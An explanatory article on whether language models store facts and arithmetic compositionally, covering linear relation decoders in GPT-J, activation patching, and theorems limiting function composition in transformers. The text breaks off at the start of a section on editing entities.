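# Limits of compositional representations in language models: stored facts, arithmetic and logical inference

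## What it means to store a fact as a relation and an entity

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. After training on enough text, such a model will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so the fact must be stored somewhere in the network's numbers. On one account, called compositional representation, the model uses a fixed rule to combine a component for the relation (capital of) with a component for the entity (France), rather than storing each fact separately. It would use the same France component for the country's language and currency, and the same "capital of" component for Japan. With 50 relations and 200 countries, 250 components would be enough to represent 10,000 facts.

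Experiments only partly support the common view that this scheme works for geography and taxonomy (a dog is a kind of mammal) but breaks down for arithmetic and logic. The simplest ways of combining a relation with an entity work poorly for some factual relations and well for some arithmetic operations. An operation such as "plus 6" counts as a relation too, with 13 as a possible entity and 19 as the answer. Part of the confusion is that "the model represents this compositionally" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

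### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that many of these experiments use, d is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron, changes each vector separately. The vector at a given position after any layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output head turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

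Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet), where the subject is the entity and the object is the answer. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) represents the subject as s, the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name at some intermediate layer, and the object as o, the last-layer hidden state from which the output head decodes the first token of the answer. On this account, the early layers add facts about Davis to s, such as that he plays the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. By about halfway through the network, s contains all the information the model needs, and the later layers then extract the fact needed to complete the prompt.

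### Three formulas for combining them

The simplest rule is addition:

o = s + b_r

where b_r is a vector that belongs to the relation r and is the same for every entity. It descends from older research on word vectors, in which, as Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, recall, the difference between two vectors captured many relationships between words. Addition is a demanding hypothesis. If we subtract the formula for Japan from the formula for France, the relation drops out: the vector for Paris minus the vector for Tokyo must equal s_France − s_Japan, and so must French minus Japanese. Every relation has to lay out its answers in the same pattern, only shifted. Nothing in s ever goes away either, so Davis's birthplace travels along into the vector for "trumpet".

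A linear decoder relaxes this:

o = W_r s + b_r

Each relation r has its own d × d matrix, W_r. A matrix can rotate, stretch or delete directions, so the one for "plays the instrument" can remove information about birthplace and map two otherwise dissimilar trumpeters to nearly the same point. Hernandez and colleagues trace the idea to a scheme that Paccanaro and Hinton proposed in 2001. When Hernandez and colleagues tested both versions, the one with a matrix matched the model's predictions better than addition did. The disadvantage is that each matrix is large, with more than 16 million entries for GPT-J.

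The third formula lets the relations share their machinery. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, used a three-way tensor, a block of numbers T with one index for the answer, one for the relation and one for the entity. The relation is now a vector r, and the tensor turns that vector into a decoder:

W_r[i, k] = Σ_j T[i, j, k] · r[j]

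Putting this matrix to work on an entity gives

o[i] = Σ_j Σ_k T[i, j, k] · r[j] · s[k]

We can picture T as a stack of matrices, one for each j. A relation's decoder is a weighted sum of these matrices, with the weights given by the relation vector. (Adding an entry to s that is always 1 lets an extra column of weights represent the constant b_r.) In the version that Christ and colleagues trained, projection matrices first map the relation and the entity into far fewer dimensions, which accounts for most of the reduction in parameters. Once T is trained, adding a relation requires one new vector.

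Addition is a special case of the linear decoder, with the identity matrix for W_r. Any finite collection of linear decoders also fits the tensor form, because T can hold one slice per relation. The tensor form is therefore a substantive claim only if T is small or if it produces the right decoder for a relation that wasn't used to fit it. Similarly, a matrix in 4,096 dimensions can reproduce an arbitrary list of answers for a few hundred entities, as long as their vectors are linearly independent. A good fit therefore means little without a held-out test, which uses entities or whole relations that the researchers excluded from the fitting.

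Adding item vectors discards their order, so "7 minus 3" and "3 minus 7" would get the same vector. A role-filler encoding distinguishes them by binding each item (the filler) to its position or function (the role) before summing. For example, item vectors x and y can be encoded as Ax + By, where matrix A represents the first position and B the second.

### A worked example

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, and take two relations (capital, language) and two entities (France, Japan). Let s_France = (3, 0) and s_Japan = (1, 0), and let the relation vectors be b_capital = (0, 2) and b_language = (0, 5). Addition gives these answers:

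| | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| capital | Paris = (3, 2) | Tokyo = (1, 2) |
| language | French = (3, 5) | Japanese = (1, 5) |

The interaction is the part of the joint effect that is left over when we add the separate effects of relation and entity. Start from Japanese. Changing only the relation takes us to Tokyo, a step of (0, −3). Changing only the entity takes us to French, a step of (2, 0). Both steps together lead from (1, 5) to (3, 2), which is exactly Paris, so the interaction is zero. As a formula:

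interaction = Paris − Tokyo − French + Japanese

Now leave the capitals as they are, but give the language relation a matrix that swaps the two coordinates before b_language comes in:

| | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| capital | Paris = (3, 2) | Tokyo = (1, 2) |
| language | French = (0, 8) | Japanese = (0, 6) |

Starting from Japanese, changing the relation now adds (1, −4) and changing the entity adds (0, 2), which gives (1, 4). Paris is at (3, 2), so the interaction is (2, −2). Going from Japan to France is a step along the first axis for capitals and along the second for languages, so no sum of separate relation and entity effects can reproduce both steps.

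For linear decoders in general the constants cancel and the interaction comes to

(W_capital − W_language)(s_France − s_Japan)

which vanishes only where the two matrices treat the difference between the countries alike. So a nonzero interaction counts against addition, and against addition only. A linear decoder produced every number in the second table. It would be a mistake to take a large interaction as proof that a model does not combine a relation with an entity by a fixed rule.

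Whether effects add up also depends on where one measures them. The step from scores to probabilities is nonlinear, so effects that add exactly in the hidden states can interact in the probabilities.

### Encoding, retrieving, chaining

The weakest sense of "compositional" concerns only how a model represents the problem. The hidden states hold the relation and the entity as separable parts before there is any answer. A role-filler code for "7 minus 3" is compositional in this sense because one can recover from it that 7 comes first and 3 second. The code need not contain the answer, 4, and a model could have a perfect code of this kind for a subtraction that it gets wrong.

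Retrieval is the stronger claim that the relation supplies an operator, such as W_r, which maps the entity's hidden state s to the answer. How much this explains depends on what s already contains. If the early layers have written "trumpet" into the state for Miles Davis, a good decoder for "plays the instrument" describes how the model reads the fact out, but not how the fact got there. Hernandez and colleagues applied their decoders to the subject's input embedding, before the early layers had enriched it, and the decoders matched the model's predictions much less closely. In arithmetic, retrieval can be hard to distinguish from computation. If a model placed its numbers at even spacing along a line, a fixed shift would correctly compute "plus 6" even if 19 was not already stored with 13.

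Chaining also requires the answer to one step to serve as the entity for the next, as in "the language of the country whose capital is Paris". This is simple algebraically, because two linear decoders in a row give W_2(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2, which is another linear decoder. It is harder in a running transformer, because the decoders described above start from an intermediate layer and end at the last one. A vector for "France" that is ready for the output head need not have the form needed for looking up facts about a country, and no layers remain to do the lookup. A model could therefore retrieve both facts correctly and still fail on the question that joins them.

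### Decodable information and information the model uses

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers often fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the state. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded, but not that later layers use it. Hernandez and colleagues' attribute lens applies a relation's decoder to the hidden states layer by layer, and it can reveal knowledge of an attribute even when that knowledge never reaches the model's output. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that cannot be extracted with a matrix.

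Wattenberg and Viégas describe one way in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour could differ from the best vector for steering it. Suppose a direction v marks toxic content, and a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's state to each token's state, so that t_i becomes t_i + A t_(i−1). After this layer, v marks toxicity in the current word and Av marks it in the previous one. A probe trained on a harmless final word will find Av and may predict toxicity very well. But if the next word depends mainly on v, subtracting Av from the state will do little to make the output less toxic. They call this plausibility argument speculative, but it would explain several reports they cite of such a difference.

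Testing whether a model uses a representation requires interfering with the computation, and the standard method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the hidden state at "France" after some layer, then runs the model on "The capital of Japan is" and replaces the hidden state at "Japan" after the same layer with the saved one. If the output changes from Tokyo to Paris, the saved state was enough to determine which country's capital the model gave.

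The direction of the swap matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a methods guide, distinguishes denoising from noising.

Denoising puts states from the intact run into the corrupted one to show which states suffice to restore the behaviour, while noising puts corrupted states into the intact run to show which ones the behaviour needs. The guide stresses that the two methods are not symmetric. Suppose two attention heads each carry the name of the country and either one is enough. Noising one head then changes nothing, so that head looks unused, but denoising it alone restores the answer.

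Patching can also put a model in a state that it would never produce on its own. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns of this especially when a patch replaces a component's output with zeros. The model's behavior in such a state may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

Patching can test a fitted decoder too. If W_r describes how the model gets from s to o, then inverting it should yield the change to s that would produce a different answer o′:

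Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues computed this edit using an approximate inverse that keeps only the matrix's strongest directions, then replaced s with s + Δs. For example, they tried to change the model's answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", Cat Stevens's instrument. They counted the edit as a success if the new answer became the model's top prediction. They call this test causality and distinguish it from faithfulness, the share of cases in which the decoder gives the reference answer. Their reference is the model's own prediction, while Christ and colleagues use the true answer.

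### One pass through the network

All of this concerns a single pass, in which the model runs through its layers once to produce one token. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token it produces becomes input for the next pass. It can therefore write an intermediate result such as "France" and then process it as an ordinary entity, starting from the first layer with all the layers available.

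Systems working in that way produced major mathematical results in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and the company published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad set of further results in October. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib organisations certifying it as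 correct a day later. In December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute had yet to decide about its prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the argument.

Thus, a limit on what a model can represent in one pass affects how much it can do between one written token and the next, and its performance on questions it has to answer immediately, but it doesn't limit what a system can prove.

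## What a fixed operation can and cannot compute

The proof that a matrix can fit an arbitrary list of answers is short. Suppose that N entities have hidden states s_1, …, s_N which are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. (N can then be at most d, the number of entries in each vector.) Choose any answer vectors o_1, …, o_N. Put the hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix S, and the answers as the columns of a matrix O. Then

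W = O (SᵀS)⁻¹ Sᵀ

satisfies W s_i = o_i for every entity, because multiplying W by S gives exactly O. Linear independence guarantees that the inverse exists.

This proof works whether or not the answers are true. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, we could shuffle the capitals of 200 countries, so that France gets Nairobi and Japan gets Lima, and fit the shuffled list as exactly as the real one.

A country outside the fit is a different matter. For a new hidden state, the formula gives

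W s_new = c_1 o_1 + … + c_N o_N

where the weights c_i are the ones that bring c_1 s_1 + … + c_N s_N as close as possible to s_new. In other words, the decoder blends the known answers in the same proportions in which the known entities blend into the new one. If a new musician's hidden state resembles those of known trumpeters, the result will be close to "trumpet". If it is at right angles to every known state, all the weights are zero and the decoder returns nothing useful.

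The attribute must therefore already be encoded in the entity's vector. Suppose that, after fitting the decoder W s + b, we assign trumpet or guitar to each of a thousand new musicians by coin toss and train the model on the results. W and b stay fixed, so the decoder can score above 50% on the new musicians only if training has encoded the assignments in their hidden states s. Those hidden states must also encode the instrument along roughly the same direction as they do for the musicians used in the fit.

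How much a decoder's success on held-out examples shows depends on the relation. Many musicians share an instrument, so for "plays the instrument", the right answer for a held-out musician has usually appeared in the fitting data. If half the musicians play the guitar, a decoder that always returns "guitar" scores 50%. Capitals are a stricter test because each country has its own, so the fitting data never included the answer vector for a held-out country. The decoder can produce that vector only if each country's state contains information about its capital, such as Paris for France, in a form that the same matrix converts correctly for every country.

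### Adding a constant

In arithmetic the answers follow a rule, and with the right code for numbers, a fixed operation can apply that rule to numbers outside the fit. The simplest code is a line:

s_n = a + n u

where a and u are fixed vectors. "Plus 6" is then a shift by 6u, and "plus k" is a shift by ku. One worked example, such as 3 + 6 = 9, is enough to find u, and from u we get every other sum. This is a perfect factorisation of the most demanding kind, with an interaction of exactly zero.

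A circle suits arithmetic that wraps around, such as finding the last digit of a sum. If the digits 0 to 9 are placed at equal intervals of 36 degrees, n has the coordinates (cos 36n°, sin 36n°) and adding k is a rotation by 36k degrees. For 7 + 5, we start at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees and turn by 5 × 36 = 180 degrees, which takes us to 432 degrees. That is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2, which is the last digit of 12.

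A rotation is a linear decoder without a constant vector. If r is the position of k on the circle, its two rows are

o[1] = r[1] s[1] − r[2] s[2]

o[2] = r[2] s[1] + r[1] s[2]

This is also the tensor form, with relation and entity vectors of only two numbers each. The tensor has eight entries, four of which are zero, and it produces the right decoder for "plus 7" even if we built it without any examples of adding 7. The number k can vary just as n can, so the circle works for binary addition modulo 10 as well as for the unary operation "plus 5".

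Yet the circle fails the test of adding separate effects. Writing p_n for the position of digit n, we can compare "plus 5" with "plus 0" on the digits 7 and 0:

p_2 − p_7 − p_5 + p_0 = (2.62, 1.90)

An operation that makes no errors can still have a large interaction between its inputs. If numbers are represented as points on a circle, adding them means adding their angles, so the coordinates of the result depend on products of the original coordinates. Whether trained models place their numbers on lines or circles is an empirical question.

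### Carries and exclusive-or

The tens digit of 27 + 15 depends on a carry from the units. Compare four sums:

| | 27 | 22 |
|---|---|---|
| plus 15 | 42 | 37 |
| plus 10 | 37 | 32 |

The interaction is 42 − 37 − 37 + 32 = 0 for the totals and 4 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 1 for the tens digits. We cannot give 27 and 15 separate contributions that always add up to the right tens digit, because the 5 in 15 changes the tens digit only when the other number's units digit is large enough.

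However, the carry needs very little beyond addition. It is 1 when the units digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, so it is a threshold on a sum. If x is the sum of the units digits, we can write it as

carry = max(x − 9, 0) − max(x − 10, 0)

For 7 + 5 this gives 3 − 2 = 1, and for 2 + 5 it gives 0 − 0 = 0. A multilayer perceptron can compute both terms with two of its units. A model could therefore get every carry right by adding its components and applying one simple nonlinear step. An experimenter who measured the tens digit would still find a clear interaction.

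Longer numbers make this harder. The carry into the hundreds depends on whether the sum of the last two digits of each number, which can be as large as 198, reaches 100. Each further digit makes the range of sums about ten times wider, but the largest sum that doesn't carry and the smallest that does still differ by only 1. A model can avoid needing this precision by passing carries from digit to digit, but this takes more sequential steps. More generally, the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that the error in approximating a function with jumps depends on the function's smoothness and complexity and on the depth of the approximator.

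Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two statements is true, and no threshold on a sum can compute it. Suppose one could. Let the first statement contribute f(0) when it is false and f(1) when it is true, let the second contribute g(0) or g(1), and let the result be true whenever the sum exceeds some number θ. Then

f(0) + g(1) > θ and f(1) + g(0) > θ

because exactly one statement is true in these cases, while

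f(0) + g(0) ≤ θ and f(1) + g(1) ≤ θ

because none or both are. Adding the first pair gives f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1) > 2θ. Adding the second pair shows that the same total is at most 2θ, which is a contradiction. The functions f and g can be anything, so a better choice of code for the two statements will not help.

Other logical operations are easy by this standard. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" holds when x + y > 1.5, "x or y" when x + y > 0.5, and "if x then y" when y − x > −0.5. Of the 16 possible true-or-false functions of two statements, only exclusive-or and its negation cannot be computed by comparing a weighted sum to a threshold. So it makes little sense to ask whether compositional representations fail for "logic" in general.

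Exclusive-or is hard only for this particular form. If true is written as −1 and false as +1, exclusive-or becomes multiplication, since the result is −1 exactly when the two signs differ. Treated as a relation, "exclusive-or with true" multiplies its entity by −1 and "exclusive-or with false" leaves it unchanged, so each has a linear decoder consisting of one number. Exclusive-or is also addition modulo 2, on a circle with two positions. Carries, by contrast, are easier for this form than for multiplication. Writing the carry for two free digits exactly as a sum of products takes nine products, because the nine non-zero rows of its 10 × 10 table are linearly independent. A multilayer perceptron can also compute exclusive-or, by subtracting the threshold for "and" from the threshold for "or".

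### Multiplication

On a number line, "times 3" is a linear decoder that stretches the line. It isn't a shift, since 4 has to move by 8 to reach 12 while 5 has to move by 10 to reach 15. For two multipliers k and k′ and two numbers n and n′, the interaction in the result is

(k − k′)(n − n′)

which is never zero when both change.

On the circle of ten digits, the same operation has no linear decoder. Multiplying by 3 leaves the last digits 0 and 5 unchanged. These two points lie at opposite ends of the horizontal axis, so the decoder's constant vector must be zero and its matrix must leave every point on that axis unchanged. The vectors for 1 and 9 add up to (1.62, 0), which is on the axis, so the matrix must leave their sum unchanged. But multiplying by 3 sends 1 and 9 to 3 and 7, whose vectors add up to (−0.62, 0).

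Adding a second circle makes "times 3" linear again. The second circle places each digit n at 108n degrees, so the digits go round three times as fast as on the first. The position of 3n on the slow circle is then the position of n on the fast one, which a matrix can copy across. The position of 3n on the fast circle is 324n degrees, or −36n, which is the position of n on the slow circle reflected in the horizontal axis. A matrix can perform this reflection too.

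If we add circles until the code has all five speeds and a constant, the vectors for the ten digits become linearly independent, and a matrix can then reproduce any table of ten answers, including a random one. A linear decoder can fit more operations when the code is richer, so we learn less from a good fit.

When both numbers can vary, the model first has to combine them in one state, for instance as Ax + By. Wattenberg and Viégas show that if A and B are random rotations, each item's features remain readable from this sum, with more error as the list grows. But every linear read-out of Ax + By is a function of x plus a function of y, and a product cannot be written as such a sum. So no matrix can extract the product from the state, even if the state contains both numbers perfectly.

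The model then needs a nonlinear step, which could take several forms. One number could set the matrix that acts on the other, as in the tensor form. Or the network could use the identity

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

which requires only sums and an approximation of squaring. Logarithms are another option, because log a + log b = log ab, so on a logarithmic scale "times 3" is a shift. But then "plus 6" stops being one: it moves 1 a long way, to 7, and hardly moves 100 at all. Large products also crowd together on that scale, where 9,801 and 9,802 are about 0.0001 apart.

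### From one answer to the next question

One operation's output is always a valid input for the next, because every result is a digit's position on the circle. Adding 5 and then 7 applies two rotations in a row, which together make the rotation for 12.

With facts, a further matrix cannot reliably turn the output vector for "France" back into a state that contains the country's language. By the argument about unseen entities, it can do so for a new country only if the output vector already contains the language. But that vector only has to contain enough information to select the word "France", so the model has to look France up.

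Attention can perform such a search. In each layer, every position computes a query from its current hidden state, matches it against the earlier positions and copies information from those that match. The query cannot use information retrieved in the same layer. If one layer retrieves the fact that John's mother is Helen, the model cannot search for Helen until the next layer.

### What the theorems on composition prove

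Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, turned this difficulty into a theorem about a single layer. Their prompts list two functions in full. For example, n sentences name each person's mother, n more give each woman's profession, and a query asks for the profession of John's mother. They considered a layer with H attention heads, each of which outputs d numbers with a precision of p bits, and proved that it cannot answer all such queries correctly if

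H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof uses three imaginary people. Faye knows the professions, Grace knows the mothers, and Xavier has the query. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know whose profession he will need, so she has to describe her entire list. There are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, two different lists will produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about one of them whenever the query concerns an entry where they differ.

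An attention layer is in Xavier's position. Each head computes a weighted average, and the sentences about professions contribute d numbers to the numerator of that average and one to the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, they contribute H(d + 1)p bits in total.

For a layer with 16 heads of 256 numbers each, which together make up GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, and 16 bits per number, the theorem starts to apply when n, the number of entries in each list, reaches about 5,300. Peng and colleagues also give a minimum error rate for random functions and queries, R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the shortfall in bits. With 10,000 entries per list, this layer would get at least 17% of the queries wrong. The minimum given by the formula never exceeds one third, though the actual error rate may.

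The result has more to do with searching in sequence than with joining two facts. Peng and colleagues remark that similar reasoning covers a prompt that asks for a single fact, such as a list of many birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", provided the answer must appear at the last token. At that position, the model must identify Einstein as the subject of the question before it can search for his birthplace. This takes two successive searches, and the model has only one layer.

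Peng and colleagues' argument relies on counting bits, so it might not apply to a layer that stores its numbers with enormous precision. In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) instead counted how many different yes-or-no patterns a layer of a given size can produce as its inputs vary. They found that even with infinite precision, a one-layer transformer needs a number of heads, a vector length or an output network size that grows as some power of n.

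This obstacle is specific to one layer of ordinary attention. The same paper notes that two layers are enough to compose two functions. It also describes a variant called Strassen attention, which scores triples of tokens instead of pairs and solves the problem in a single layer of constant size.

Relations with several answers per entity may be harder. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use the example of deciding whether two researchers have a co-author in common, which requires the model to check every possible intermediate person. They prove that one layer of ordinary attention cannot do this at small size. They also see no solution with any constant number of layers, but they don't prove that none exists.

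For deeper models, the main result comes from Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They proved that an L-layer decoder, the kind of transformer in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, cannot compose L functions in sequence if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. This holds without any unproven conjecture. The task is artificial in two respects. The prompt lists the functions in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them, and each function after the first takes a second argument from the query at the very end, so the model cannot combine the tables in advance. With L + 1 layers the task becomes easy, and the model needs only a number of parameters that grows as a power of log n.

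Real models don't come close to meeting Chen and colleagues' condition. Our layer has Hdp = 2¹⁶, so for L = 1 the prompt would need at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, which is more than 10⁷⁷. For L = 2 it would need 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The theorem establishes that a modest increase in width cannot always make up for missing depth, but it gives no reason to expect a model with dozens of layers to fail on a two-hop question.

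Two later papers extend the result to other designs. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) considers models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation because it compresses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. With L − 1 layers of ordinary attention, such a model can fail at L-step composition even if 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention follow each ordinary layer. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a related limit for state-space models, which process text in order with a memory of fixed size. According to the same paper, such bounds do not automatically apply to every task with several steps. They transfer only if function composition can be translated into the new task without greatly enlarging the input or changing its order.

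Each added layer can extend the chain of functions a transformer composes by more than one step. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) constructs a transformer that combines neighbouring functions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that each layer after the first doubles the length of the chain covered. It composes 2k permutations (functions that reorder N items) in log₂ k + 1 layers, so four layers handle 16 permutations. The construction needs vectors with kN(3 + log₂ k) entries, which is 480 for k = 8 and N = 10. Because this width grows with k and N, the construction doesn't conflict with Chen and colleagues' theorem, which concerns narrow models.

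Writing out intermediate steps can substitute for extra layers. Chen and colleagues show that a single layer can solve their L-step task if it writes out L intermediate results. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, studied a closely related case with hard attention, in which each head copies from the single best match instead of averaging. They proved that a single layer with any fixed number of heads needs exactly t written steps to apply a function t times, once the input is long enough. The result holds for any vector length or precision.

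Peng and colleagues showed earlier that the number of written steps one layer with ordinary attention needs grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)). The chain in their proof has √(n/(Hdp))/100 steps, which for our layer is less than one step until n passes 655 million.

Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on logical reasoning that applies to transformers with any constant number of layers. The computation of such a transformer requires only an amount of memory that grows as the logarithm of the prompt's length. If widely accepted conjectures hold, this is too little memory to decide whether any chain of permitted steps leads from the premises to a conclusion, to evaluate an arbitrary circuit of logical operations, or to solve a system of equations modulo 2 (a set of linked exclusive-ors). Peng and colleagues stress that these limits take effect only beyond some unknown size. The relevant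 depth of reasoning must also exceed roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length, about 20 steps for a million tokens.

Peng's and Chen's bounds on composition concern functions that the prompt spells out. Facts in the model's weights don't have to pass through attention, so Faye's problem doesn't arise. In Chen and colleagues' definition, the perceptron after each attention layer may compute any function, so it could store the answer to every two-hop question separately. The number of questions makes this impractical. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of invented facts with 500 names and 20 relations, in which every question starts from one of 100 people. That allows 40,000 two-hop questions and 16 million four-hop ones. With enough training, small models learned to answer unseen four-hop questions in a single pass, finding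 the intermediate people one after another in successive layers.

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them efficiently. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, by Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, reports that models trained from scratch needed more examples to learn a combined task than to learn all its parts separately.

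## Fitting one linear map to each factual relation

If we fit a matrix to a list of entities and answers, it may only memorise the list. Hernandez and colleagues largely avoided this by deriving each relation's decoder from measurements of how GPT-J's output state responds to small changes in the entity's hidden state.

Let F(s) be the last-layer state that GPT-J produces when the prompt asks for a capital and the country's hidden state at some intermediate layer is s. Changing one of the 4,096 numbers in s slightly will move each of the 4,096 numbers in F(s) by some amount. These rates of change form a matrix W, called the Jacobian, which does for F what the slope does for a curve. Near a country with state s_0,

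F(s) ≈ F(s_0) + W(s − s_0) = W s + b, where b = F(s_0) − W s_0

This linear map is a tangent to the model's behaviour at one country, such as France. Because F runs through many nonlinear layers, the tangent at France may not give the right answer for Japan, as it would if F were exactly linear. The experiment tests how far from France the tangent stays accurate.

For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b at eight entities and averaged them. The prompt for each entity began with the other seven as worked examples, which made GPT-J more likely to answer the intended question. They repeated the procedure 24 times with different random sets of eight entities.

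The averaged matrix turned out to be too flat. Between two athletes, the model's output state changed about 2.5 times as much as W predicted for the sport they play. Between two first names, it changed 4.3 times as much as predicted for the birthplace that the name suggests. A staircase has the same property: the ground is level wherever you stand, but the stairs still climb. Hernandez and colleagues point to layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network, and they correct for the shortfall with a constant β:

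o = β W s + b

Setting β to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J raised average faithfulness from 43% (at β = 1) to 59%. At β = 0 the decoder gives the same answer for every entity, which still matched the model's answer 17% of the time.

An ordinary regression fitted to eight entities did worse than the map built from derivatives. We would expect this, because the regression can only output combinations of the eight answers it was fitted to, while the derivatives reflect how the model's later layers treat directions that the eight examples don't cover.

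### Which relations have a decoder

The test set had 47 relations: 26 factual, eight commonsense, six linguistic and seven about stereotypes, such as the gender associated with an occupation. It contained about 11,000 facts, and Hernandez and colleagues evaluated their decoders only on the roughly 5,500 that GPT-J got right. They did not test numerical relations, logical inference or questions with several steps, so their results cannot show that facts are more linear than arithmetic, although arguments for that claim usually start from these results.

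They report robust decoders for 48% of relations. In their detailed results, the decoders for 22 of the 46 relations reach a faithfulness of at least 60%. Twelve of those 22 relations have ten or fewer possible answers, and four have only two. The decoder for whether an occupation suggests someone old or young scores 68%, but always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%.

Here are the results for geography, for the one taxonomic relation and for three others:

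| Relation | Possible answers | Entities GPT-J got right (average) | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → largest city | 24 | 16 | 92% | 99% |
| Country → capital | 24 | 16 | 88% | 99% |
| Country → language | 14 | 15 | 88% | 99% |
| Country → currency | 23 | 19 | 58% | 98% |
| Landmark → continent | 5 | 798 | 56% | 91% |
| City → country | 21 | 18 | 44% | 89% |
| Landmark → country | 91 | 565 | 36% | 68% |
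| Object → category | 10 | 53 | 85% | 93% |
| Verb → past tense | 76 | 61 | 95% | 97% |
| Pokémon → next evolution | 44 | 29 | 15% | 25% |
| Company → CEO | 287 | 90 | 6% | 31% |

The decoder works better for some geographic relations than for others. The three high scores come from a set of 24 countries, eight of which are used to build the decoder, leaving only 16 for the test. In the two relations with hundreds of landmarks, the decoder agrees with the model much less often, even when the only possible answers are five continents. GPT-J's answers are also close to linear when it has to name a country's capital, but much less so when it has to name the country a city is in.

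The scoring method also inflates the results for some relations, because Hernandez and colleagues compare only the first token of the answer. The 69 universities in their data have only 37 different first tokens, since many names begin with "University of". The decoder's score of 64% for where a person studied is therefore probably too high.

### Taxonomy and word forms

Taxonomy has a good score of 85%, but this comes from a single relation, an object's category (as in "a dog is an animal"). The relation has only ten possible answers and about 53 test objects.

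Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, applied the same method to a wider set of relations, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, the decoder matched GPT-J in 95% of cases, or in 90% using the matrix without the constant b. They report a single average for all the other relations, including hypernyms (the broader categories to which things belong), of 61% with the constant and 40% without it.

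Taxonomy has less support than the common claim suggests. Linear decoders do well on it in one small test, but in a larger one it belongs to a mixed group on which they do much worse than on word forms. Word forms such as "walk" and "walked" are therefore a safer example of a typical success than taxonomic pairs such as "dog" and "mammal".

Even the 90% figure needs some care, because a bare stem can count as correct when the model's own answer begins with the same token. Producing a stem from the word it belongs to is a minor achievement. Xia and Kalita also checked whether the matrix produced whole words. It did so for all 42 plurals, but for nouns ending in -ness, such as "righteousness", it gave the full form in only seven of 48 cases and the bare stem in 35.

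Without the constant b, the score drops from 61% to 40%. The constant is the same for every entity, so it cannot account for the difference in colour between a banana and a tomato, but it can move the result towards colours in general. Xia and Kalita saw this in Llama-7b when they tested the colours of things in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. The matrix alone scored 19%, and adding the constant raised this to 70%. For plurals in the same languages, the constant raised the score only from 56% to 68%.

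BERT is an older model that reads a whole text at once rather than predicting the next token. In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, Gawin (2025) took 3,600 pairs of concepts and trained a classifier to identify from BERT's states whether each pair was taxonomic (dog, animal), part and whole (wheel, car) or functional (stove, cooking). The classifier reached 79% accuracy with BERT unchanged, where guessing would give 33%, and 90% after BERT was trained further on the task. Pairs of the same type lay close together in BERT's states only after that further training.

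The classifier receives both concepts and predicts the type of relation between them, so it never has to find "animal" from "dog". Gawin's result shows that information about the relation type was available before the extra training, though not as a main organising feature. This result gives no reason to expect that a taxonomic decoder would work well.

### Editing the entity

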